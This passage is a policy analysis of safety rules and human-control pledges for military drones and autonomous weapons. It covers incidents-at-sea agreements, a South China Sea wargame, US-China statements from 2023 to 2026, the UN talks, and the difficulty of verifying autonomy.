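The Conversation's *Downing of US drone in Russian jet encounter prompts counterclaims of violations* reports Russia's counterclaim that the Reaper was flying towards Russia with its transponder off and had entered an area Russia had declared for its operations against Ukraine. The 1972 agreement provides for advance notice to warn others of dangerous activities, but such notice does not normally entitle a state to close international airspace. The transponder complaint is a more useful guide to future rules, because a drone that broadcasts its identity and position is easier to distinguish from an attack.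 However, its owner would often rather keep a reconnaissance flight secret.

Extending the agreement to drones would probably not have prevented the collision. Russian pilots had flown dangerously close to crewed American ships and aircraft that the agreement protected. In November 2017, a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. CNAS doubts that any such measure would have stopped the 2023 interception, since a state can break an agreement if it wants to.

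The gap mattered more in the aftermath. In 1983 American officers could point to a specific promise that the Soviets had broken. In 2023 the United States could cite general international law and show a video, but no agreed text clearly covered a drone. The two navies had still held a review in Moscow in May 2021 (Mccurdy, 2021, *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*), but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since made such meetings much harder.

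Euronews' *A reckless and unprofessional act* (2023) cites an average of 400 interceptions a year between Russian and NATO aircraft before 2022. If one in a thousand ended in a collision, a collision would happen about every two and a half years. Rules that made each encounter slightly safer would therefore be worth having even if they did not restrain a pilot who meant to cause damage.

### The exercise on a South China Sea crisis

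CNAS tested possible rules for uncrewed craft in a workshop with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The participants included American officials, serving and retired officers, diplomats and staff from AI companies. Founders Pledge's fund gave $100,000 and helped to arrange another $100,000. Founders Pledge reports that one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before, which may be an exaggeration but shows how new the subject was.

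Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the exercise, which was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The organisers split the participants into groups and asked each group to imagine how the crisis would unfold if a particular set of rules had already been in place.

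The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. But the exercise suggested that the rules might fail in a full-blown crisis. Both governments might set them aside to use drones to apply pressure without killing anyone, as Lin-Greenberg's research would predict.

These are expert judgements from one exercise, and Founders Pledge's account of the participants mentions no Chinese officers. The 1973 war suggests that rules can survive a crisis, but the two fleets were supporting allies and had no territorial dispute of their own, whereas China would be defending waters it claims in the South China Sea. The China-India border may be a closer comparison. Agreements there did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but CNAS credits them with limiting the deaths, because the troops fought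 with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

### The proposed measures

Shugart's report for CNAS recommends rules that a rival can check by watching. A rival can see where a drone goes, what lights it shows and sometimes what weapons it carries. It can also compare a broadcast position with its own radar. It cannot see whether software or a person is in control, or when the drone has orders to fire. The main proposals differ a good deal on this test:

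| Proposal | Can a rival check it? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend CUES and the 2014 and 2015 memoranda to uncrewed craft | Yes, from behaviour | China has to agree |
| Standard signals and radio frequencies | Yes | They do not reveal the level of autonomy |
| No blinding or jamming of sensors and control links | Partly, since the victim may not know who did it | Jamming is a main defence against drones |
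| Notice when a craft is out of control | Partly | A government could give false notice |
| Zones without armed uncrewed craft | Partly, above water | Owners may want armed drones there most |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Hardly at all | The Pentagon does not discuss which ships or aircraft carry them |

A notice of lost control could prevent a stray drone from looking like an attack, but only if the rival believed it. Suppose a drone heads for a Chinese ship, and China thinks malfunction and deliberate probing equally likely. If sending a notice has no downside, a government will send one in both cases, and China will learn nothing from it. Now suppose both sides agree that anyone may destroy a craft whose owner has declared it out of control. Owners might then send notices for 80 percent of real malfunctions but only 5 percent of probes, because sending one would mean giving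 up the drone. A notice would then raise China's estimate of the chance of a malfunction from 50 to 94 percent. The figures are illustrative, but such a clause would make notices much more credible.

Exclusion zones would give commanders more time to respond. If armed drones had to stay 100 km from a rival's ships, a drone flying at 200 km/h would need half an hour to reach them, and a drone boat at 60 km/h would need 100 minutes. A cruise missile at 850 km/h would cover the same distance in seven minutes, so the zones would help little where missiles were the main threat.

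The 1989 agreement is a partial precedent. It let either government propose a "special caution area", where commanders would keep in contact and take other agreed precautions. Shugart doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree on permanent zones, but thinks that either could announce a zone during a crisis. The United States would find it hard to accept one near Taiwan, because the CNAS plan for the island's defence depends on armed drones within 80 km of the shore.

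The ban on nuclear weapons fits Shugart's own test poorly, because he lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things a rival cannot readily verify. The ban may still be worth agreeing to because neither side would give up much. It is also the only measure the two sides could not suspend.

For everything else, Shugart proposes letting either government declare its uncrewed craft exempt at any time. This makes the rules easier to accept, and an announcement would at least be more visible than a change in a drone's software. But a government that suspended safety rules in the middle of a crisis would give its rival a strong reason to expect an attack. A fixed delay between the announcement and the exemption, such as 72 hours, would reduce that danger.

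The workshop also considered a "shoot second" declaration, a promise that armed autonomous craft will return fire but never fire first. No one could check the promise in advance, and it would not help if software mistook a harmless event for an attack. But it would give others a public standard for judging a government's conduct after an incident.

### Whether Washington should adopt the rules alone

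In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart gives three reasons for going ahead with rules for uncrewed craft without China. The United States would probably program its craft to behave safely anyway, so it would concede little. A public declaration with allies would put pressure on Beijing. And even if Chinese drones behaved erratically, American ones would not add to the confusion, much as a careful driver has fewer accidents even when others drive recklessly.

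How much this improves safety depends on what causes collisions. Suppose each side's craft make a dangerous mistake in 10 percent of encounters, and American rules cut the American rate to 1 percent. If a single mistake is enough for a collision, the risk falls only from 19 to about 11 percent. If a craft operating safely can usually avoid the other, so that a collision takes mistakes on both sides, the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Many encounters in open water are probably of this second kind, but deliberate harassment, as in the Reaper incident, is not.

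Predictable craft are also easier to drive away. If American drone boats always turned away, a Chinese captain could clear an area by steering at them. The collision regulations partly solve this problem, because in many encounters they require one vessel to give way and the other to hold its course. A drone that followed them strictly would sometimes stay on course when a ship steered at it, and its owner would have to accept some collisions.

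Shugart acknowledges that a declaration might make China more suspicious, since the United States would be writing the rules. A larger weakness is that a declaration lacks the exchange of complaints that made the 1972 agreement effective. Soviet officers could object to the way American fighters approached their bombers and get it changed. China would have no such stake in a text it had not negotiated.

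A government has good reason to adopt, on its own, rules for lights, radio frequencies, navigation and notices of lost control, because they help even if only one side follows them. The case for adopting exclusion zones alone is much weaker, since a government that kept its armed drones out of an area while its rival did not could lose an important part of its defence.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

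Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed applying the 1972 model to military AI in a 2021 paper for CNAS. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) still recommends an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would create a forum where governments shared information about the deployment of weapons that use machine learning. He suggests building it on the existing American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* notes that the 2014 memorandum already provides for a yearly assessment of incidents. The two sides could begin by adding uncrewed craft to that agenda.

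Such a forum would have less evidence than the Cold War reviews did. In the 1970s, crews from both navies could describe a collision they had seen. After a clash between drones, the most useful evidence might be the software's record of what it detected and why it reacted, which neither government would want to hand over. They could instead exchange video, positions and times, which reveal less about how a weapon works. The video of the Reaper's last minutes showed much of what happened without exposing any software.

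Annual meetings are too slow to stop a crisis, and so are the procedures in some other agreements. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a state has 48 hours to explain unusual military activity, and a meeting can follow within another 48. Drones could be corrected faster than crews, however. When the US Navy changed the way its pilots approached Soviet bombers, it had to instruct every squadron, but a government that accepted a complaint about its drones could correct the whole fleet with one software update. It could also reverse the update just as quickly, and its rival would find out only at the next encounter.

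## Pledges to keep humans in control of military AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have promised in several forms that people will stay in control of AI in war. Unlike the rules for encounters, which cover what a drone does where a rival's crews can watch it, these promises concern who decides what it does, which nobody can observe from outside. They are political rather than legal, and none of them provides for inspections. They differ in who made them and in how much of a drone's behaviour they affect.

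### Four commitments

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised text that November, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states pledge that senior officials will oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, that each system will have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested, and that their forces will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not pledge to have a person approve each attack. The February version also called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

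For a drone near a rival's coast, the clause on switching systems off matters most. But switching the drone off depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Each state judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took up the nuclear promise again when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American readout, the government's own summary of the meeting, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout contained an equivalent sentence. The presidents signed nothing, so the commitment exists only in the two readouts, and Biden left office two months later. The readouts still have some value because neither government can easily claim that the other made the promise up.

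The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. If software wrongly reported an attack and a president had eight minutes to respond, an order to retaliate would still satisfy the promise because a human gave it. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would probably satisfy it too, since officers in a bunker gave the final order.

The Hague conference grew into a series known as REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how governments dropped out. China endorsed the 2023 joint declaration but not the Blueprint for Action, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the Pathways to Action. The United States, China, Russia and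 Israel declined.

The Spanish text was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. It drew on a report in which an international commission of experts recommended human responsibility at every stage of a system's life, a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes, and a permanent forum for talks on military AI.

Both great powers had already accepted some of this elsewhere. The American declaration of 2023 covers testing and oversight, and Xi had agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear decisions two months after China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint. Their refusal in Spain is therefore better evidence of their priorities than of an objection to human control as such. A month before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. Under his memo, AI agents would work on everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

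At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a drone strayed towards a rival's ship, the incident could be reported through either the AI channel or the military one. The two governments should agree in advance which to use, because a duty officer who calls the wrong office loses minutes.

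### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the business channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Bessent's words, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

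- Humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The three promises differ in what they allow. Under the first, a boat breaks the understanding every time it fires at a target it chose itself. Under the second, it may fire on its own as long as the action is not major. Under the third, a person must be involved in launching a major operation, but the weapons could then choose their own targets until it ended.

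China's account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not connect AI with military operations, and it presents the sentence as Xi's call rather than an agreement between the two leaders. The two governments had published the same promise in 2024, but in 2026 the Chinese readout did not repeat the promise that Treasury Secretary Bessent described. Bessent may still be right, since Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons, but China would find it easier to deny his more specific version later.

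Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out nine days after the meeting. The most obvious gap is the word "major", which could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people at risk, the target or the place. "Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer approves each target, watches and can intervene, or wrote the rules three weeks earlier. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 were involved, but they had only about a minute to question their computer's output.

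Planning software raises the same difficulty at a higher level. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes during operations in Iran. Those operations would satisfy even the strictest of Bessent's versions if officers approved every strike, however closely they followed the software's suggestions.

In RAND's wargame, a pledge about major operations would probably have missed the smaller clashes that led to China's final missile salvo.

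### The United Nations talks

A wider group of governments was negotiating in Geneva in the same week under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Talks on autonomous weapons under the treaty have gone on for more than a decade. Their latest three-year mandate was running out, and a review conference had to decide what would follow.

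An overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to complete it within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 21 November, the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

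Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny attribute the outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States. Hiebert recalls that Russia had already stated its position openly in a UN debate in May 2023, when a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

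A treaty might do less for crisis stability than its supporters hope. The convention exists to limit suffering in war, so its negotiators mainly ask whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians and whether someone can be held responsible for its mistakes. A drone boat that attacks only warships could pass both tests and still start a war by attacking one at the wrong moment. Requiring a person to approve each attack would make that less likely, but it is doubtful that the states most likely to deploy such boats against each other would agree. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

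### What each would change for an armed boat

In a hypothetical case, an armed American boat patrols off a Japanese island with nobody aboard. Its commander has set it to fire on any vessel that comes within two kilometres.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | Form | Effect on the boat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | Non-binding text | Its owner should test it, define its task and be able to switch it off |
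| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | Matching readouts | None, unless it carries a nuclear weapon |
| REAIM summit in Spain, February 2026 | 35 states, not the United States or China | Non-binding text | None |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China, in different words | Bessent's account and a general Chinese statement | Either a person approves every shot or nothing changes, depending on the wording |
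| UN mandate, November 2026 | 128 states | Agreement to draft a text that may not bind anyone | None yet |

If a Chinese coastguard cutter came within two kilometres and the boat fired, Washington could say that it had kept all of these promises except the strictest of Bessent's three versions. An officer had sent the boat out and chosen the distance, and one boat firing on one cutter is not a major operation. A government could also program 300 drones to launch if a fleet crossed a certain line, and say that a human had been involved because an official had approved the line.

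American domestic rules constrain the boat's design more than any of the pledges do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation here too, but officers have to obey the directive. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and also to make sure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", two aims that can conflict. China's military can take some reassurance from reading these documents, but Washington can change them unilaterally.

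It is harder to find out what rules China's own forces follow. Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that could pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The researchers suggest that one motive is the political leadership's distrust of its own officers. Xi's purges have removed more than half of the most senior officers from their posts. A leader who trusts software more than his generals may understand "human control" differently from an American official. He may want to control the machines himself and leave his officers as little discretion as possible.

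### Two Cold War measures

Governments have made useful agreements without full verification before. Two from the end of the Cold War help to explain when this works.

The Stockholm Document of September 1986 dealt with the fear that an army might use an exercise as cover for an attack. Thirty-five states accepted it, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other country in Europe. It was politically binding, like the pledges on AI, but its authors replaced words such as "major" with numbers:

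- A state had to give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or of an amphibious landing or parachute drop with 3,000 troops.
- At 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or drop, it had to invite observers from all the other states.
- A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse. It had 24 hours to reply and had to let inspectors in within 36 hours of the request, and the inspectors had 48 hours to work.
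- No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. An inspection could take three and a half days from request to departure. That was fast enough because an army needs weeks to assemble 13,000 soldiers and cannot easily hide them.

The document had gaps. A state could hold a surprise alert without advance notice, as long as it notified the others when the troops started moving. Able Archer 83, which had so worried Soviet air commanders, would have fallen below the thresholds because it was an exercise for headquarters, with few troops in the field. The document covered what inspectors could count, which is very little in a rehearsal of nuclear release procedures.

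The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 worked in almost the opposite way. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. American forces finished their withdrawal by mid-1992.

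Without verification, outsiders could not work out how many Soviet tactical warheads remained, because Western estimates of the original number differed by several thousand. American officials later accused Russia of keeping weapons it had promised to eliminate.

Bush accepted this because he would have wanted to withdraw the weapons even if Moscow had cheated. With the Warsaw Pact gone, most of the countries that short-range missiles in Germany could hit were no longer enemies. After the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, he worried more about Soviet warheads falling out of central control than about a Soviet attack, and American withdrawals made it easier for Gorbachev to collect those warheads. Unverified promises are safest when each side gains from keeping its own and loses little if the other side cheats.

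| | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Presidential initiatives, 1991 | Human control of military AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rival was promised | Notice of large exercises | Withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons | That people will make the important decisions |
| How it could check | Observers and short-notice inspections | Hardly at all | Not at all |
| What a cheat would gain | The chance of a surprise attack | Weapons it had little use for | Faster weapons that still work under jamming |
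| Time needed to go back on the promise | Weeks | Weeks or months | Minutes |

Verification of the AI pledges is weak, as it was in 1991, and the temptation to cheat is closer to that of 1986. The temptation is small in peacetime, when communication links work and a person can easily approve each shot, but it grows once jamming starts.

### Why inspectors could not count autonomy

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure a missile's motor, but no comparable part shows whether a weapon is autonomous. Two drones from the same production line can look identical, carry the same camera and warhead, and differ only in a software file that makes one wait for an operator and the other attack what it recognises.

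Even if the owner let inspectors read the software, they would have to work out from a very large program how the drone would behave in situations that nobody had tested. They would also have to establish that the other 500 drones in the depot ran the same program, and that the owner would not replace it after they left. A fingerprint of the code, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, would help them compare the drones but wouldn't show whether the owner would replace the program later. The owner would also be revealing to its rival how the drone recognises a ship, which is what the rival would need to know to fool it.

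Hardware gives some evidence of whether a weapon can operate without human control. A weapon with no radio receiver or control wire cannot take orders in flight, so it must follow a fixed route or operate autonomously. But a weapon with a receiver may also be able to operate autonomously, and many drones will carry both a link and the software to replace it. Removing a drone's camera and processor would prove that it couldn't recognise targets, but its pilot would need the camera too.

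Checking computing power would not help an inspector much, because a simple attack boat needs only image recognition, which runs on cheap chips that also have harmless uses. Confining software to the cloud is a more sensible limit for large language models. When OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, its head of national security argued that the deal's cloud-only terms meant its models could not end up inside weapons, since an autonomous weapon needs to run its software on the battlefield.

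### Substitutes for inspecting the software

States could get around this problem by limiting what can be seen, such as how many armed drones they keep in an area and where they keep them. Following the Stockholm model, two governments could agree to give notice before more than a certain number of armed uncrewed craft took off or left port within a day, and to invite observers above a higher number. These limits would not restrict autonomy, but they would restrict the size of the force, and 50 drones can do less than 5,000 whether people or software choose the targets.

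Limits on weapon numbers depend on the chance of detecting cheating. Suppose a government declares 40 storage sites and hides extra drones at four of them. Three random inspections a year, the Stockholm maximum, would give a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four. Ten would give a 70 percent chance. Neither figure covers undeclared sites, and a few hundred small drones fit in an ordinary warehouse. Cheating is easier to detect with larger weapons. A drone boat with a range of 750 km needs a slipway or a crane, and a rival's satellites can watch both.

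An owner that relies on hiding its launchers would also resist telling inspectors where they are, because an enemy could use the list of sites to choose targets. It could instead declare a total and let inspectors count launchers only at a few sites it had to use anyway, such as factories and ports.

Arms control researchers have proposed sealed logs as a way to check afterwards how a weapon was used. Each weapon would record when an operator activated it, its mode, what it detected and who approved the shot. The owner would publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records, but not the records themselves. After an incident, it could release the relevant log, and the rival could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the record since the fingerprint was published.

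This would have been useful after the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, when the American account took days to match the ship's own tapes. But the fingerprint only proves that the record has not changed since the owner sealed it. An owner could have designed the software to write false approvals or left some drones out of the system. Even an accurate entry showing that an operator pressed a button does not show whether the operator had looked at the target. A drone that lost its link and then exploded would leave no log unless it had sent one earlier, and its owner is most likely to have let it act alone when the link was jammed.

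Demonstrations have the opposite weakness. A government could invite a rival's officers to pick a few drones at random and watch them wait for permission to fire, but the officers would learn only how those drones behaved that afternoon. Russia's display of a missile canister in 2019 had the same weakness.

Some demonstrations could still prevent a misreading. If Chinese officers had seen that an American drone circles for ten minutes and then flies home when it loses contact with its operator, they would be less likely to mistake the circling for an attack. But the United States would hesitate to demonstrate this, because China would then know that jamming sends the drones away. Governments can therefore reveal the behavior of surveillance drones more easily than that of attack drones.

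The remaining option is a costly signal, a step that would set back a government with aggressive plans much more than one without them. Any government can promise to keep a human involved, so a rival learns very little from the promise. Storing warheads a few hours' drive from the drones would be a stronger signal. It would spoil a surprise attack but might do little harm to a defender waiting for an invasion fleet, because loading thousands of soldiers onto ships takes days and is visible in satellite pictures. Inspectors could also check it, at least for the larger weapons, since a long-range attack drone weighs 50 to 100 kg less without its warhead.

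Separation has two drawbacks. A force without warheads can't reply to a missile attack that comes with no warning, so the owner would be betting that an invasion would start with ships rather than missiles. And in a crisis, the trucks carrying the warheads would look like preparation for an attack, as the Soviet warhead convoy in Cuba could have. The owner could ease the second problem by announcing the movement when it began and explaining its purpose, similar to the Stockholm rule for alerts. The rival might not believe the explanation, but at least the movement would not be secret.

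Governments could exchange such steps as Bush and Gorbachev did, each announcing its own and waiting for the other to respond. The main difficulty is finding steps that match. In 1991 both sides had short-range nuclear weapons deployed in much the same way, and each could withdraw them. Around Taiwan the American drones would be on allied islands, while many of China's can take off from its own coast and have nowhere to withdraw to. If Washington kept its long-range attack drones off Japan's southern islands, China would have to do something different in return, perhaps keeping landing ships out of the ports nearest Taiwan. Xi would then be giving up preparations for a war he says he has the right to fight, while the United States may not yet have deployed the drones it was promising to keep away.
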